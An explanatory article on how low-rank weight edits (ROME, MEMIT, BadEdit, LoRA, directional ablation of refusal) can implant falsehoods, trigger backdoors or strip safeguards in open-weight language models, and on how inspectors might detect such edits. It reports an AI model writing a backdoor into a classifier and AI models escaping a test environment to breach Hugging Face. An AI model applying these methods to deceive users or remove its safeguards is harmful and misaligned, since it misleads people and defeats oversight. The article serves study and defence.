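# Low-rank tampering with honesty in open-weight language models, and how to detect it

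## What a low-rank edit is and what it could do to a model's honesty

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The parameters, or weights, are numbers, usually billions of them, that the model uses to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known families of open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights can change any of the numbers, save the result and upload it for other people, under the old name or a new one. Users of a closed model can't do this, because they only send text to a company's servers and have no access to the weights.

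Most such changes are useful, as when a hospital adapts a general model to medical notes or a hobbyist makes one write better dialogue. But the same freedom would let someone make a model mislead people on a chosen subject while behaving as before on everything else. The change might be very compact, in a precise sense from linear algebra.

### Weights, the residual stream and directions

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying a vector x (a list of numbers) by a matrix W gives another vector, Wx. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream. This vector has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream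 as a communication channel, because every layer reads from it through one matrix and adds its result back through another. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so an edit to a single layer can affect much later layers.

Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in this stream. Roughly, if they record the stream on many true statements and many false ones, the two groups separate along a line. They can then read the concept by measuring how far a new vector points along that line, and can often change the model's behaviour by pushing the vector one way or the other. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness and refusal among the concepts that researchers have both read and manipulated this way.

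*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong claim, that models represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. Counterexamples refute the strong claim. Days of the week lie on a circle, for instance, and one study of two models found no linear representation for relations whose terms rarely appear together in text, such as a company and its chief executive. Truthfulness and honesty are among the features found to be linear, in Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Even for such features, the result can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) scored only 62 to 75% at telling black pieces from white, but 99% at telling "my" pieces from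 "yours". An "honesty direction" is therefore specific to one model, one layer and one definition of honesty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

### A change of rank one

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models of around 8 billion parameters, has 16,777,216 entries. Changing all of them independently would require choosing that many numbers.

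Some changes to the matrix take far fewer numbers to specify. Two vectors, u and v, with 4,096 entries each, can define a change that adds the i-th entry of u times the j-th entry of v to the matrix entry in row i and column j. This takes 8,192 numbers, one for every 2,048 entries of the matrix. The change is written uvᵀ ("u times v-transpose"), and its rank is one. For example, u = (2, 0, 1) and v = (0, 1, −1) give a three-by-three change with the rows (0, 2, −2), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −1). Every row is a multiple of v, and every column is a multiple of u. A change has rank r if r is the smallest number of such products that add up to it. For the large matrix, the rank can be as high as 4,096, and "low rank" means far below that.

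What the edit does follows from one line of algebra:

(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + u(v·x)

The term v·x is a single number that is large when the input x points along v, zero when x is at right angles to v, and negative when x points the opposite way. The edited matrix returns its old output plus u multiplied by this number, so v determines which inputs the edit responds to and u determines what it adds.

Suppose the matrix writes into the residual stream, v matches the activity that appears when a text mentions a certain company, and u points towards "false" along the stream's truthfulness direction. In the ideal case, the model would shift towards falsehood only when the company comes up. Alternatively, u could encode one specific wrong fact about the company.

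The ideal case is hard to reach because the formula has no threshold, so an input that overlaps slightly with v gets a small amount of u. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions overlap by about one part in 64, but activations in a real model are far from random and can overlap more. Models appear to represent more concepts than the stream has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is known as superposition. An editor who wants the edit to affect only the intended inputs has to find a v that barely overlaps with the activations from ordinary text, or rely on the non-linear parts of the model to suppress the small unwanted changes.

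### Three meanings of "small"

People call edits of this kind small, and they can mean three things that have little to do with one another.

Low rank is about structure. The rank-one change above, if u and v have no zeros in them, alters all 16,777,216 entries.

A sparse edit changes few individual weights, but it isn't necessarily low-rank. For example, adding 0.001 to each diagonal entry of the matrix changes 4,096 entries, about 0.02% of the total, and this edit has the full rank of 4,096.

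The size of a change is usually measured by squaring every entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Rounding all the weights to a coarser number format is a small change by this measure if the format is fine enough, although it alters nearly every weight and has high rank. A change to a single weight can be enormous even though it has rank one and is as sparse as a change can be.

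Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, gives a case where the meanings come apart. He changed about 0.0002% of the parameters of Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion, so that a trigger in the input made it print a fixed marker word. That took 332 seconds. On eight ordinary prompts the edited model's next-token probabilities hardly moved. Set beside the original weights, however, the edit was glaring: the most altered row stood 226 standard deviations above the average row difference. The edit was sparse and quiet, and anyone with the original could have found it. (Printing a marker word is also a long way from a plausible lie.)

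A low-rank edit also doesn't guarantee a narrow effect. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad habit, here writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in general. In a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, the broad misbehaviour was worst at rank 1 and fell close to zero as the rank rose to 64. One explanation is that a very low-rank edit has too little capacity to learn a mechanism specific to the narrow habit, so training uses a general "bad character" direction that the model already has. Smaller models did not show the pattern, so it may not generalise. Still, an attacker who wants a model to lie about only one subject has reason to worry that a very low-rank edit will affect its behaviour more broadly.

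The standard tool for finding low-rank structure is singular value decomposition (SVD). It splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, each with an output direction, an input direction and a strength (its singular value), and lists them from strongest to weakest. If an inspector subtracts a trusted original's matrix from the suspect's and applies SVD to the difference, a rank-one edit shows up as one strong piece, plus a small residue from rounding the edited weights to a 16-bit format. The strong piece also gives u and v, up to scale, so the inspector learns what the edit responds to and what it adds. SVD is much less helpful on the suspect's matrix alone, because the edit is mixed in with thousands of pieces from ordinary training.

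### LoRA adapters, and changes that leave the weights alone

Most low-rank edits in circulation come from ordinary use of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a training method that Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021) to save memory. It freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W, giving W + BA. *BaLoRA* (2026) calls A the "reduction" matrix, which reduces the input to r numbers, and B the "reconstruction" matrix, which turns those numbers into a full-width output. At rank one, A is v and B is u. Training usually starts with B at zero, so the model is initially unchanged. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, using rank 4 for two of the attention matrices in each layer cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

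The owner of the trained pair can publish it as a separate file, called an adapter, or add BA into W and publish only the sum. The merged model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed, and nothing in its file separates the edit from the original weights. Tanveer points out that an inspector can at least examine and remove a separate adapter.

Such edits can change a model more than their size suggests. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-one adapter for each of 448 matrices in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding less than 0.03% to its parameter count. Together, the adapters recovered 73 to 90% of full fine-tuning's gain on reasoning tests. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that rank one was enough to restore safe behaviour in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning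 model.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) gives the smallest example, and the one closest to deception. It compares a single rank-one adapter, on one matrix in one layer, with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. The rank-one adapter did as well or slightly better at instilling risky economic choices and insecure code. It scored somewhat lower (0.66 against 0.72, and 0.56 against 0.68) on two versions of a game in which the model has to manoeuvre a user into saying a secret word. These tasks don't measure honesty, but the results make it hard to argue that a rank-one edit is too weak to matter.

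Someone who runs a model can also change its activations while it runs, without editing its files, for example by adding a vector to the residual stream at every token. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as changing a model's weights or its internal representations, so it covers both methods. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three open-weight models, two of them with safeguards built in during training, and found that hostile instructions or run-time removal of refusal broke the safeguards with no change to the weights. An attacker can use a run-time change to deceive strangers only on computers the attacker controls, whereas a weight edit is copied with the file and affects anyone who runs it. Inspecting the published files cannot reveal a run-time change. Some interventions exist in both forms, including abliteration, which permanently stops a model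 from refusing requests by removing one direction from its weights.

### Honesty, accuracy and error

A model that says something false may be lying or mistaken, and detecting lies requires different methods from detecting mistakes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish the truth, the model's belief, and its statement. A model is accurate when its belief matches the truth, and honest when its statement matches its belief. It lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief in order to get someone to accept that statement. "Belief" here is shorthand for what the model represents as true, whether or not models have minds.

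Across 27 models from early 2025 or earlier, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60).

Suppose two drugs are dangerous in combination, and a user asks about them.

| Case | What the model represents | What it states |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and accurate | dangerous | dangerous |
| Plain error | safe | safe |
| False belief written in | safe, because of the edit | safe |
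| Lie against an intact belief | dangerous | safe |

The user gets the same bad answer in the last three rows. A plain error and an implanted false belief also look alike inside the model, though they differ in how they arose. By the definition above, a model with an implanted belief is honest, and it is the editor who deceives the user. The model's statement conflicts with what it represents only in the last row, so that is the only case even a perfect lie detector could catch.

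The last two rows of the table are harder to tell apart than they look. Ren and colleagues take a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, as long as it answers related questions consistently. That works for a model that lies under pressure. But if an edit made the model repeat the same falsehood without pressure, and in its answers to related questions, the falsehood would pass as a sincere belief.

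Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, call an implanted belief deep only if the model uses the claim in loosely related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much like things it learned normally. Direct edits to chosen weights mostly failed these tests. They tended to install one consequence of a false fact and leave the rest of the model's knowledge inconsistent with it. LoRA fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, often passed, except when the claim was absurd (for example, that gravity follows an inverse cube law). Compact edits can therefore implant either shallow or deep false beliefs, and an inspector cannot assume either kind.

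### Who edits, who is deceived, and about what

A re-uploader can edit a popular model and publish the copy under a confusingly similar name or as a convenient compressed version, as PoisonGPT demonstrated in 2023. A fine-tuner can publish a real derivative, such as a legal assistant that works well, with the edit hidden among thousands of legitimate changes. An insider at the developer, the site that hosts the files or the company that deploys them can swap in an edited file. The developer can also make the edit before release, so that the public never sees a clean version. Hossain and colleagues also include accidental tampering, where a well-meant adaptation weakens a safeguard.

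Most of the people deceived did not choose the model themselves, such as customers of a chatbot whose maker they could not name, or staff reading a software-generated summary. The company that chose the model may be a victim as well. Attackers would want a subject where a wrong answer benefits them and few people check, such as a product's safety record, a disputed event, a candidate, a drug interaction, or the security of a piece of code. The narrower the subject, the less likely a general test is to cover it.

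A successful attack has to make the model state the falsehood while leaving the rest of its behavior normal. Attackers can already remove a model's refusals while leaving its other abilities mostly intact. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models and, for every one, found a form of tampering that made it comply with harmful requests while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. This shows that open-weight models are vulnerable to tampering, but removing all refusals is easier than planting a single falsehood, so it remains unclear whether the subtler attack works.

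The exposure has grown quickly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, up from 339 million a year earlier. Automated systems account for many of these downloads, and a single download can serve a whole company, so the count is a better guide to the trend than to the number of users. Derivatives are built on very few base models, with Qwen models the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44.0% of the 2026 scientific papers that relied on a single model family used an open-weight one. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have used downloaded Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

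The congressional report behind that story is a political document that argues against China, and it treats the original developer as the main danger. But its description of the supply chain applies no matter who tampers with the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) observes that a firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, none of which have to disclose where the model came from.

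Sites that host models are targets too. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main public registry for open models, and obtained internal credentials. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) attributes the break-in to two OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder altered any public model.

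### What the inspector has to compare with

How an inspector can look for such an edit depends mainly on what else is available besides the suspect model.

Sometimes the inspector has a trusted reference, a copy of the original model that they have good reason to think is clean. If the suspect model is supposed to be the same one, its weights should match the reference's, and any difference needs explaining. Comparing the weights makes it easy to catch a careless re-uploader.

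More often, including when a fine-tuner has something to hide, the inspector has only a claimed ancestor. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a parent model in a tag, which Lambert and Brand use to trace derivatives, but the uploader may have named the wrong parent or left out an intermediate model. Even if the tag is correct, the inspector still has to separate the malicious edit from legitimate fine-tuning, which has changed the same matrices and is often low-rank too because it was done with LoRA.

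In the worst case, the inspector has no trusted reference model, either because nobody can trace the suspect model's ancestry or because its developer is under suspicion. The inspector can then examine only the suspect model's weights, answers and internal activations. An official release does not help if a dishonest developer, or an insider with access to the weights, made the edit before publication. The release contains the same edit, so subtracting its weights from the suspect model's gives a matrix of zeros.

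## The case that a falsehood can be written in by a small edit

Model editing means changing chosen weights directly, without ordinary retraining, so that a model answers differently on some point. Researchers developed it to correct errors and update old facts with little compute. They often test it on false facts, because if a model starts giving a wrong answer that was improbable before the edit, the edit must be the cause. Much of the research on repairing models is therefore also evidence about how to corrupt them.

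The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It makes a rank-one change to one matrix in one layer.

### Finding where the model looks up a fact

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Its first matrix and a non-linear function turn the token's residual stream vector into a longer vector, and its second matrix turns that into an update, which the layer adds to the stream.

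To find out which part of a language model recalls facts, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle". They first ran each statement normally and saved the activations. Then they added random noise to the tokens naming the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Finally, they repeated the noisy run while restoring some of the saved activations, and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

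Restoring the middle-layer feed-forward output at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention at the same token recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later carries those facts to where the model uses them.

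### How ROME changes one fact

ROME treats the second feed-forward matrix in a layer, W, as a store of keys and values. The key is the vector k that enters W when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. The value is Wk, the output that the layer adds to the residual stream. To change the model's answers about the Space Needle, ROME edits W so that the Space Needle's key returns a different value.

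Before changing any weights, the editor records the subject's key, k\*, averaged over several short texts that end with the name, and then searches for a new value, v\*, that would make the model complete the sentence with the new answer, such as "Paris". The search penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the tower's location without changing what kind of thing it is.

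The last step changes W so that k\* returns v\*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Λ is the difference between the value the editor wants for k\* and the value the matrix returns now, scaled so that the edited matrix returns the wanted value. C is the covariance matrix of the keys, which describes the directions they usually point in. Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is a rank-one change uvᵀ, with u = Λ and v = C⁻¹k\*.

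For example, let W and C both be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Let the key be (1, 0) and the new value be (0, 1). Then C⁻¹k\* is (1, 0), the divisor is 1, and Λ is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The change has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It maps the key (1, 0) to the new value (0, 1). It still maps (0, 1) to itself, because that key is at right angles to the edited one.

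The covariance matters because real keys are rarely at right angles. Suppose ordinary text produces two keys, (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the editor wants to change only the first key's value. If C were still the identity, the edit would add all of Λ to the second key's value too, changing it from (1, 1) to (0, 2). Computing C from the two keys instead gives it the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). C⁻¹k\* is then (1, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 1), so the second key's value stays at (1, 1). The edited matrix has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and it maps the first key to (0, 1).

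As a side effect, the input (0, 1), which used to return itself, now returns (1, 0), but ordinary text never produces that input in this example. The covariance shifts the edit's side effects towards inputs that seldom occur, which is what someone hiding an edit would want. It can't remove the side effects completely, because some keys in a real layer will still overlap with the edited one.

### How well the false facts take hold

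Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements to which the unedited model assigned a low probability, making one edit at a time. The table gives their results for 2,000 such edits to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The last column covers related subjects for which the original answer is correct. For instance, if an edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

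| Method | Prefers the false answer | Prefers it when the prompt is reworded | Still prefers the true answer for related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Plain fine-tuning of the layer implanted the falsehood but also spread it to nearly all related subjects. Limiting the size of the change stopped the spread, but then the falsehood often disappeared when the wording changed. ROME avoided both problems, though the model's score on related subjects fell by about four points.

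These scores only compare two answers, so a model passes if it gives the false one a higher probability than the true one, even if it would write something else. The text that edited models generated is more informative. After an edit to make Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit did not change the field it gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME with the limited form of fine-tuning on 50 inserted facts, and were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact. They also found it somewhat less fluent, a loss that the automatic measures had not detected.

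Each implanted fact is also narrow because it holds in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. This fits with Slocum and colleagues' finding that direct edits mostly failed their tests of deep belief. But an attacker may not need deep belief, because a customer who asks whether a company has recalled a product will usually read one answer and leave.

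ROME also changes only one fact at a time. Meng and colleagues soon extended it to thousands of facts with MEMIT (*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*), which calculates the changes together and spreads them over several middle layers. Each fact contributes one key, so the change to any one matrix has a rank no higher than the number of facts, or at most 10 for ten falsehoods about a company.

An edit's compact structure can also help an inspector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of ROME's update to identify the edited layer.

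### PoisonGPT

In July 2023 Huynh and Hardouin of Mithril Security showed in *PoisonGPT* that someone could edit a model this way and distribute it under a trusted-looking name. They downloaded GPT-J-6B, which the research group EleutherAI had released, and used ROME to make it name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", with the "h" missing.

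In their scenario, a school downloads the model to build a history tutor. A student who asks who first set foot on the Moon gets the false answer, but the model answers another question correctly, so the school has little reason to suspect anything.

Huynh and Hardouin also compared the edited model with the original on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found that accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that a site screening uploads with benchmarks would let the edited model through. They are probably right, but this comparison is weak evidence. ToxiGen has nothing to do with the Moon landing, so an edit confined to that fact shouldn't change the score, and a much clumsier edit might not either. A test of related facts, like the one Meng and colleagues used, would have better shown how well hidden the change was.

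The look-alike name was the easier half of the attack to defend against. Hugging Face already allowed only EleutherAI's administrators to upload under the real name, so the trick depended on a user missing one letter. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin announced that the model was malicious. The pair were promoting AICert, a product for proving where a model came from, so they had a commercial reason to make the threat look serious. Even so, they showed that the whole attack was possible with published tools, though not that anyone outside the demonstration believed the false answer.

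### Attacks on newer models

GPT-J dates from 2021 and had no training to refuse harmful requests or avoid misinformation. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five later models that had safety training, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tried to implant common misinformation, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", and specialist falsehoods full of rare terms, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination".

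They compared ROME, fine-tuning of a single layer, and in-context editing. In-context editing did best on four of the five models, but it puts the false statement in the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged, so only the results for ROME and fine-tuning matter here.

The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the implanted falsehood after a ROME edit. "Direct" is a standard question ("What do vaccines contain?"), "reworded" is a paraphrase of it, and "implied" requires the model to apply the falsehood to a related wording ("What do immunizations contain?").

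| Model | Common: direct | Common: reworded | Common: implied | Specialist: direct | Specialist: reworded | Specialist: implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 90 | 70 | 72 | 52 | 47 | 29 |
| Mistral-v0.1-7b | 85 | 40 | 55 | 83 | 43 | 17 |
| Mistral-v0.2-7b | 73 | 54 | 53 | 58 | 49 | 13 |
| Alpaca-7b | 45 | 32 | 23 | 53 | 38 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7b | 75 | 47 | 49 | 80 | 61 | 13 |

Safety training did not stop the edits, but their success rates varied and were below the 99% that Meng and colleagues reported, partly because the test was harder. The model had to give the false answer, whereas in Meng and colleagues' test it only had to rank the false answer above the true one. On reworded questions, ROME succeeded about half the time on average. The success rate of fine-tuning one layer varied even more, from 29% on direct questions about common misinformation in one Mistral model to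 88% in Llama3-8b.

Chen and colleagues report that specialist falsehoods are generally harder to implant than others. With ROME, most of the difference is on the implied questions, where the average success rate falls from about 50% for other falsehoods to 16% for specialist ones. The rate falls from about 74% to 65% on direct questions and differs by only about a point on reworded questions. An attacker could therefore implant a falsehood about an obscure drug, but the model would often fail to repeat it when a user called the drug by another name.

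The edits had almost no effect on general ability. Llama3-8b lost at most 1.3 percentage points on any of four tests of knowledge and reasoning after ROME edits that implanted misinformation. Edits meant to correct the model's errors caused a slightly larger drop on one of the tests (2.5 points). So general benchmarks couldn't distinguish edited models from clean ones, or malicious edits from helpful ones.

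Side effects did show up on a different kind of test. Chen and colleagues used ROME to write stereotyped statements about gender into Llama3-8b, one at a time, and then asked it questions where the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell. Averaged over five statements, the model's share of biased answers rose from 63.8% to 86.4% on gender and from 29.6% to 51.1% on race. So an edit that doesn't show up on general tests can still affect answers well beyond its subject. But a stereotype is a broader claim than a false fact about one product, so it may spread more easily.

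### Edits that wait for a trigger

An inspector can find a false fact by asking the model about it. A backdoor is harder to find this way, because the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Attackers usually implant backdoors by training the model on altered examples. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *BadEdit* that model editing needs far fewer of these examples.

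BadEdit compares its method with ordinary training on GPT-2 XL, using a rare word as the trigger and a negative label for any text containing it. With ordinary training on 15 examples, the backdoor worked 73.65% of the time, and it took more than a thousand examples to pass 95%. Regardless of the number of examples, the model lost about a quarter or more of its accuracy on an unrelated question-answering task. BadEdit's method used 15 examples and took about two minutes, reached success rates of up to 100%, and largely preserved the model's normal performance. The backdoor also survived later fine-tuning, so a company that adapted the model to its own work might not remove it.

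BadEdit uses ROME's model of keys and values, but it takes a key from each example because a trigger can appear in any sentence and its key varies with the words around it. It also adds clean versions of the examples to protect normal behaviour. If the editor uses each example once, the change to any one matrix has a rank of at most 30, so the edit is still low-rank, but not rank-one like ROME's.

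Li and colleagues tested BadEdit on classifying text, checking facts and controlling the sentiment of a conversation. Fact-checking comes closest to deception, since a trigger that reverses a verdict makes the model output something false. But they chose triggers that almost never occur in normal text, such as "cf", partly so that ordinary use wouldn't set them off. This suits an attacker who can insert text into the prompt. An attacker who wants to mislead strangers about a company would need the company's name as the trigger, and ordinary fine-tuning data is much more likely to contain that name than "cf".

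Sutton, Zhou and colleagues described a more selective attack in *Stealth Edits to Large Language Models* (2024). It makes a small change to the weights that sets the model's response to one prompt chosen by the attacker, and it requires no knowledge of the training data. They also found that the intrinsic dimension of the model's features helps predict how selective such an edit can be. Roughly, the more directions the features spread over, the less likely an unrelated prompt is to overlap with the chosen one. An inspector would have almost no chance of guessing the prompt, but the edit deceives only people whose input closely matches it.

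### Language models as weight editors

All these methods require someone who can run the target model and calculate the update, or at least use code that does. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, tested whether a general-purpose language model could make such an edit from a plain-language request. They gave five models a target model's weights and a description of the backdoor they wanted. The editing models could inspect and change the weights, but they had no examples of the task and could neither run the target nor calculate gradients, which training uses to adjust each weight.

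One target was a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to sort news articles into four categories. The backdoor was meant to make the model label any article ending in the word "flag" as Sports. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced an edit that worked on all 1,710 test articles, while accuracy on normal articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. The edit changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total. The other four editors failed on this target, with success rates between 0.88% and 3.45%.

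On a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits, all five succeeded, and GPT-6 Astra changed only six weights. Four of the five succeeded on an image classifier. These results describe the edited models that were returned, and Wang and colleagues warn that they don't show how likely a new request is to succeed.

Making a request like this requires no knowledge of linear algebra, so if the ability extends to larger targets, many more people could tamper with a model. The evidence does not yet show deception, since choosing the wrong news category is much simpler than telling a plausible lie in conversation, and the target was tiny by current standards. Wang and colleagues counted changed weights and did not measure rank, so these edits were certainly sparse but may not have been low-rank. They also point to related work with higher stakes, a Microsoft Research method from November 2026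 called Lazarus, which reprograms a few dormant neurons so that a trigger makes an AI agent take malicious actions.

### From single facts to whole subjects

Editing one fact at a time is poorly suited to an attacker who wants a model to mislead people about an entire subject, including on questions the attacker never thought of. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to mislead in this way using a small amount of data.

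Each of their training sets had 1,500 questions with answers, divided equally among geography, history, science, music and films. All 300 answers in one subject were misleading, and the other 1,200 were accurate. They then tested each trained model on 100 new questions per subject and counted an answer as deceptive if it was wrong and the original model had answered the same question correctly.

| Model | Deceptive answers on the target subject | Deceptive answers on other subjects |
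|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.3% | 4.4% |

The models had learned to be wrong about a subject in general, since the test questions were new to them. Of these results, this is the closest to the attack that open-weight users should worry about. However, the way Vaugrante and colleagues count deception doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model still represents the right answer, which the original model knew. Some of the wrong answers could therefore be lies told despite an intact belief, and others could come from beliefs that the training had damaged.

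The training also left traces, including a clipped style of answering that could make users suspicious. In a separate test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro produced more offensive text after training on 100 misleading trivia answers, although none of the training examples were toxic. On a scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity scores rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

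All four fine-tuned models are closed, and OpenAI and Google did the training on their own servers, so the rank of the changes is unknown. The only open-weight model in the 2025 experiments, Llama 3.3 70B, was prompted but not fine-tuned. When told to deceive, it gave wrong answers about 98% of the time, but it rarely kept up the deception when asked the questions again later in the conversation. The journal version, *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks* (2026), reports that targeted fine-tuning also works in high-stakes domains and on ideologically charged subjects, but its abstract mentions no open-weight models.

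An open-weight model would probably be an easier target. OpenAI's fine-tuning service tended to block datasets made up entirely of misleading ideological examples but accepted them when Vaugrante and colleagues mixed in accurate ones. Someone training a downloaded model faces no filter and can choose a LoRA adapter of any rank. Rank-one adapters have led models to make risky choices and write insecure code about as well as rank-32 ones, so a low-rank version of this attack may well work. We can't tell from Vaugrante and colleagues' results how low the rank could go before the deception spread to other subjects.

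## The case that honesty itself can be edited as a direction

ROME and its successors change a model's answers about particular facts. Another kind of edit would leave the model's stored facts unchanged and change whether its answers match them. If honesty corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, an attacker could try to remove or reverse it. The edited model would, for example, still represent two drugs as dangerous together but output that they are safe. Such an edit could also affect questions the attacker never thought of, because it wouldn't depend on any one fact.

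### Finding a direction and removing it

Researchers can find a direction with the difference-in-means method, which uses two sets of prompts that differ mainly in one respect. For example, one set might ask for true answers and the other for false ones. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the residual stream at the same layer and token position, averages the vectors within each set, and subtracts one average from the other.

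Suppose the stream had only two entries, and the averages were (3, 1) for the first set and (1, 1) for the second. The difference is (2, 0). Dividing it by its length, 2, gives r = (1, 0), a vector of length one.

There are two common ways to use the result. Activation addition adds the difference to the stream while the model runs. Here it moves (1, 1) to (3, 1), so later layers process a prompt of the second kind as if it were one of the first. Subtracting has the opposite effect. Directional ablation removes whatever part of the stream lies along r:

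x′ = x − r(r·x)

This turns both (3, 1) and (1, 1) into (0, 1), so later layers can no longer use the direction to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Replacing r with −r gives the same result because the two minus signs cancel, so flipping the vector doesn't reverse the ablation.

### Writing the removal into the weights

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, show how to get the same effect by changing the weights. The editor replaces every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

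W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

Take r = (1, 0) and let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). Then rᵀW is (2, 1), and r(rᵀW) has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 0). Subtracting r(rᵀW) from W leaves the rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). Given the input (1, 1), W returns (3, 3) and the edited matrix returns (0, 3), which is the same as ablating r from (3, 3).

The change to each matrix has rank one, with u = −r and v = Wᵀr. The edit changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream, each time with the same u. A Llama model with 32 layers has 65 of these matrices, two per layer plus the embedding matrix that turns tokens into vectors.

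Run-time ablation and the weight edit are equivalent only if the ablation removes the same direction at every layer and token, and the edit covers every matrix that writes to the stream and any biases (constant vectors) the layers add. Suppose the editor changes only W in the example, and earlier layers have put (5, 0) into the stream. After the edited layer the stream holds (5, 3), whereas run-time ablation would leave (0, 3). Editing the earlier matrices too would have prevented the 5. The proof also assumes that each matrix's output goes straight into the stream, so a model that rescales the output first would need an adjusted edit.

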